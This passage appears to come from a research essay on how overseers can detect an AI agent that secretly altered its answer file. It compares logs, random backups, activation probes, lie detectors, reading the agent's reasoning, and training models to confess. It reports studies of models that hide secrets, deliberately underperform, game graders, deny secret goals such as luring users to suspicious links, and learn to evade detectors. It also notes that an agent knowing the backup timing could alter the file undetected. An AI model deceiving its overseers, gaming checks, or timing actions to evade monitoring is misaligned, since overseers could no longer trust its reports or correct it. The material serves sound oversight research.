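No number of log readers can match this. To catch 70% of alterations, a panel that flags every trace would also have to flag 62.5% of clean logs (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.70), and so 63% of honest runs. The backup does much better because it depends on the file directly rather than through the log. On average, it removes about half the overseer's initial uncertainty, measured in bits, while the log removes 7%.

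| Evidence | Alterations caught | Honest runs flagged | Chance of alteration after an alarm | Chance after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late log | 20% | 2% | 53% | 8.3% |
| Backup | 70% | 1% | 89% | 3.3% |
| Either one | 76% | 3% | 74% | 2.7% |

The last row assumes that the two kinds of evidence are conditionally independent, so that an alteration the backup misses is as likely as any other to leave a trace in the log. If the backup catches every alteration that leaves a trace, adding the log catches nothing more. If the backup catches no alterations that leave a trace, the two together catch 90%. Even with independence, when the log shows a trace that the backup does not confirm, the chance of an alteration is only 25%. An overseer who wants as few wrong verdicts as possible should therefore rely on the backup alone, though one who is more worried about missing alterations might investigate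 those traces.

The 70% figure also holds only if the agent cannot influence what the backup catches. If the agent knew when the service made its first copy, it could always alter the file before then, and the backup would catch nothing. An overseer who still trusted the 70% figure would put the chance of alteration at 3.3% when the backup found no change, but the true chance would be about 10%. The copies should therefore be made at random, secret times. A log that runs from the start, like Ghosh's, avoids the problem.

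A better record also allows milder penalties. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes making the penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection, so that even a small chance deters an agent that weighs expected gains against expected penalties. If cheating is worth G to the agent, the penalty has to exceed 5G when the overseer relies on the late log, but only about 1.4G with the backup. Honest agents would also lose less to false alarms, an average of 0.014G per run with the backup compared with 0.10G with the log.

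With this approach, the overseer has to trust the people and machines that keep the record, and must have chosen the right thing to record. The overseer can tell from a copy of the file that the answers changed, but not whether the agent was cheating or believed it was correcting a mistake.

### Reading the agent's internal states

A language model produces text by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, through many layers. If a fact affects what the model does, some of those numbers must depend on it. Researchers commonly look for the fact with a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in the activations. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* reports an early experiment that trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers could usually still recover the right answer.

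In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying they knew it. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and a third gave advice suited to the user's gender. A smaller model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret.

Information from the activations generally helped the auditor. The same information from the original models, before they had learned the secrets, mostly did not, so the useful signal came from the secret itself. Writing the opening of an admission and letting the model continue it was a cruder method but worked better. In two of the three settings, this or a similar trick let the auditor find the secret more than 90% of the time. Methods that read activations did worse on direct questions, apparently because a model can refuse to answer without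 using the secret, in which case the activations may contain nothing about it.

An earlier draft of the paper reported much better results for reading activations in the secret-word setting. The models' training data was so narrow that the secret affected their activations even when it was irrelevant. Once Cywiński and colleagues mixed in ten times as much ordinary conversation, most of the advantage disappeared. Experiments on specially trained models can therefore make concealed knowledge look easier to find than it would be in practice.

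In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) avoided artificial secrets by using Chinese models whose developers had trained them not to discuss certain political subjects. The models often refuse questions on these subjects or answer falsely, but they sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they have the knowledge. The test had 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might mention. Over ten attempts per question, the smaller of the two main models, with 8 billion parameters, stated 26% of the facts before training on honest answers about unrelated subjects and 73% afterward. Two methods that need no access to a model's internals also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no method removed all the false answers.

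The researchers could score this test because other models knew the same facts. They also showed a censored model its own answer as if another system had written it, and asked whether the answer was accurate. The model did nearly as well as an uncensored one. That method would fail on the answer file because a fresh copy of the agent, unlike a copy of a censored model, would not have the fact. The overseer would have to examine or question the session that did the work, before that session ends.

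### How reliable lie detectors are

Lie detectors need to extract less from a model's internals, because they only have to show whether a statement contradicts the model's beliefs. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared four detectors: two probes, a method based on how the model answers unrelated questions, and an AI judge that reads the model's written reasoning. They scored each by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on lies and on honest statements, so guessing scores 0.5.

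When Cooney and colleagues instructed models to lie, the detectors worked fairly well, especially on more capable models. They then trained 13 models to hide something, such as that they knew the user's gender or were deliberately failing at mathematics. On these models, the scores of the three detectors that did not read the reasoning fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. One of the probes failed when training had produced the behaviour but still worked when a prompt had produced it, so the training itself seems to have defeated the probe. The researchers conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

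Probes can also rate honest statements as more deceptive than lies. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* reports that each of five probes in a lie-detection contest gave significantly inverted results of this kind on at least one unfamiliar dataset. AI judges did better partly because they could use their own knowledge to infer what the suspect knew. They lose that advantage when the agent knows something they don't.

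Balanced accuracy can overstate how useful a detector would be when misconduct is rare. Suppose every agent in the answer-file example denies altering the file, and a detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 errs equally often on lies and honest denials. In 1,000 runs, it flags 82 of the 100 guilty agents and 162 of the 900 innocent ones, so only 34% of its alarms are right. For a detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.65, only 17% are right. The backup has a balanced accuracy of 0.845, close to the better detector's, but 89% of its alarms are right because it so rarely accuses an innocent agent.

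*Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that penalising the lies a detector catches during training can make a model either more honest or better at evading the detector. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, the share of deceptive answers under one training method ranged from 25% to 95%, depending on how strongly the training kept the model close to its original behaviour. When that constraint was weak, almost all of the models' answers were lies that the detector missed. An overseer who trains against a detector therefore needs separate evidence that the model has become honest, because the model may instead have learned to evade the detector.

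### Reading the agent's reasoning

In Cooney and colleagues' experiment, the judge that read the models' reasoning held up much better, scoring 0.82 on the models trained to hide something. Those models reasoned openly about the secret and then denied it in their answers. But the test favoured this judge, because the researchers had used the written reasoning to confirm that the models held the hidden beliefs. A model that also concealed the fact in its reasoning would not have qualified for the test.

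Some evidence suggests that models have little control over what they write in their reasoning. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports a 2026 finding that reasoning models followed restrictions on their reasoning 2.7% of the time at the median, compared with 49% for restrictions on their answers. More reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, lowered the rate for reasoning further. An agent that cannot keep a subject out of its reasoning when instructed to would probably also find it hard to keep a secret out.

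Reading the agent's reasoning reveals what the agent alone knows only if the reasoning mentions the fact and the company has saved that reasoning. In the answer-file example, anything the agent wrote before logging began is lost. The overseer can still ask the agent about the file and read the reasoning that precedes its answer. The overseer should probably not give this job to another copy of the same model. The newsletter also reports that models were up to five times as likely to approve an action when it appeared as their own earlier turn.

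Some causes of a model's behaviour may never appear in its reasoning or in any later account. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, gave models multiple-choice examples in which a star always marked the right answer. The models then sometimes chose a starred answer that was wrong, and justified it with arguments about the subject that never mentioned the star. The paper suggests that the process that writes the explanation may have no access to the real cause. If so, the model is not hiding anything, and better questions would not reveal the cause.

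They also found in their main experiment that learning to spot one kind of lie does little to help a model spot other kinds. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings and trained models to recognise their own lies. They scored the results by how often a model rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer. The score rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other kinds. Models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked whether they had. The labels were uncertain, and about a quarter changed when a stronger model reviewed them.

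### Rewarding the agent for admitting misconduct

The agent could also tell the overseer what it knows, but it needs a reason to do so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 models built with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalties, that they do not confess to when asked. Several groups have therefore tried to train models to confess.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method in which a model does its task and then writes a separate confession. The confession lists what a good answer should have achieved and whether the model's answer achieved it. An AI judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the task, so a model that cheated can keep the reward it got by cheating and earn another by admitting it.

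Barak and colleagues expect honesty to be the easiest way to earn the second reward, even if the judge is fallible. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating then has the higher expected reward on the task. In the confession, the model could try to fool the judge, again with a 50% chance of success, or it could point to the exact line where it cheated. Honesty has the higher expected reward if the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time. Checking one admitted fault is much easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

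An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports this. The model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words, and the judge became worse at noticing failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but their accuracy still rose to nearly 100%, because the judge could easily confirm a miscount once the model had pointed it out.

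Training made models more likely to admit misconduct clearly on a range of other tests, but not on a test of deliberate underperformance. On that test, the models often admitted giving wrong answers without explaining that they did so to avoid a consequence of scoring well. These tests put little pressure on the models to lie in their confessions, so the training may have made the confessions more thorough without making the models much more honest. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model might confess honestly to what the overseer asks about but omit problems nobody thought to ask about.

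In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) put more pressure on the model to lie. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully reported whether its answer had been right. After training, they gave it long tasks with a secret goal, such as getting a user to open a suspicious link, and told it never to reveal the goal.

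When asked afterwards, the original model always denied having a secret goal. The trained model almost always admitted it, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of the runs where it had no secret goal. Under further questioning, it revealed 28% to 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. The trained model still admitted its goal on three of the four tasks when the researchers supplied a harmless cover story. The training did not stop the model from pursuing secret goals, but the model admitted what it had been told to do whether or not it had succeeded.

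The training worked only under particular conditions. It did almost nothing to reveal the details of the secret goals if the model learned to admit errors that had been written into its answers without also learning to make them. In another version, the questions were so hard that the model confidently believed wrong answers. Teaching it to call those answers false mostly eliminated the effect, while teaching it to report its own mistaken belief largely preserved it. The model seems to have learned to report what it believed, which is what an overseer wants from an agent with a private fact. However, the secret goals came from written instructions, and Li and colleagues caution that goals acquired in training might behave differently. A model may also pursue such a goal without being able to describe it.

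### What a confession can be checked against

Nobody in either project checked a confession against a fact that only the model knew. Li and colleagues trained the model on questions whose answers they already had, and relied on its honesty carrying over to other subjects. OpenAI's judge can compare the confession with the model's work, but has no list of correct answers.

In the answer-file example, the work may show no trace of an alteration. If the log is clean, a judge that rewards whichever report seems more probable would reward a denial, because the chance of an alteration is then only 8.3%. Training with this judge would teach guilty agents to deny. To prevent this, either the agent's admission must come with evidence the judge can test, or the judge must catch some false denials.

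Let v be the chance that the judge accepts a guilty agent's honest admission, and s the chance that the company has a copy of the original answers to compare with the agent's report. If the judge accepts every denial that no copy contradicts, a false denial succeeds with probability 1 − s, so honesty pays better when

v > 1 − s.

If guilty agents can usually support an admission, for example with original answers the judge can verify, v might be 95%, and the company would need copies in just over 5% of runs. If the judge accepts only half of honest admissions, the company needs copies in more than half of the runs. With the sceptical judge discussed under debate, who counts silence or an unsupported denial against the agent, the company would need fewer copies, but the judge would also turn down many innocent agents.

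This calculation assumes that the agent cannot tell which runs have copies and gains nothing else by lying. An agent that expected a confession to lead to retraining, for example, might still lie. The overseer must also guard against false confessions. When Cooney and colleagues asked an ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B about hidden goals and similar misconduct that nobody had trained into it, the model confessed on 17 to 27% of the questions. If innocent agents confessed that often to altering the file, and guilty ones always did, 29 to 40% of confessions would be true.
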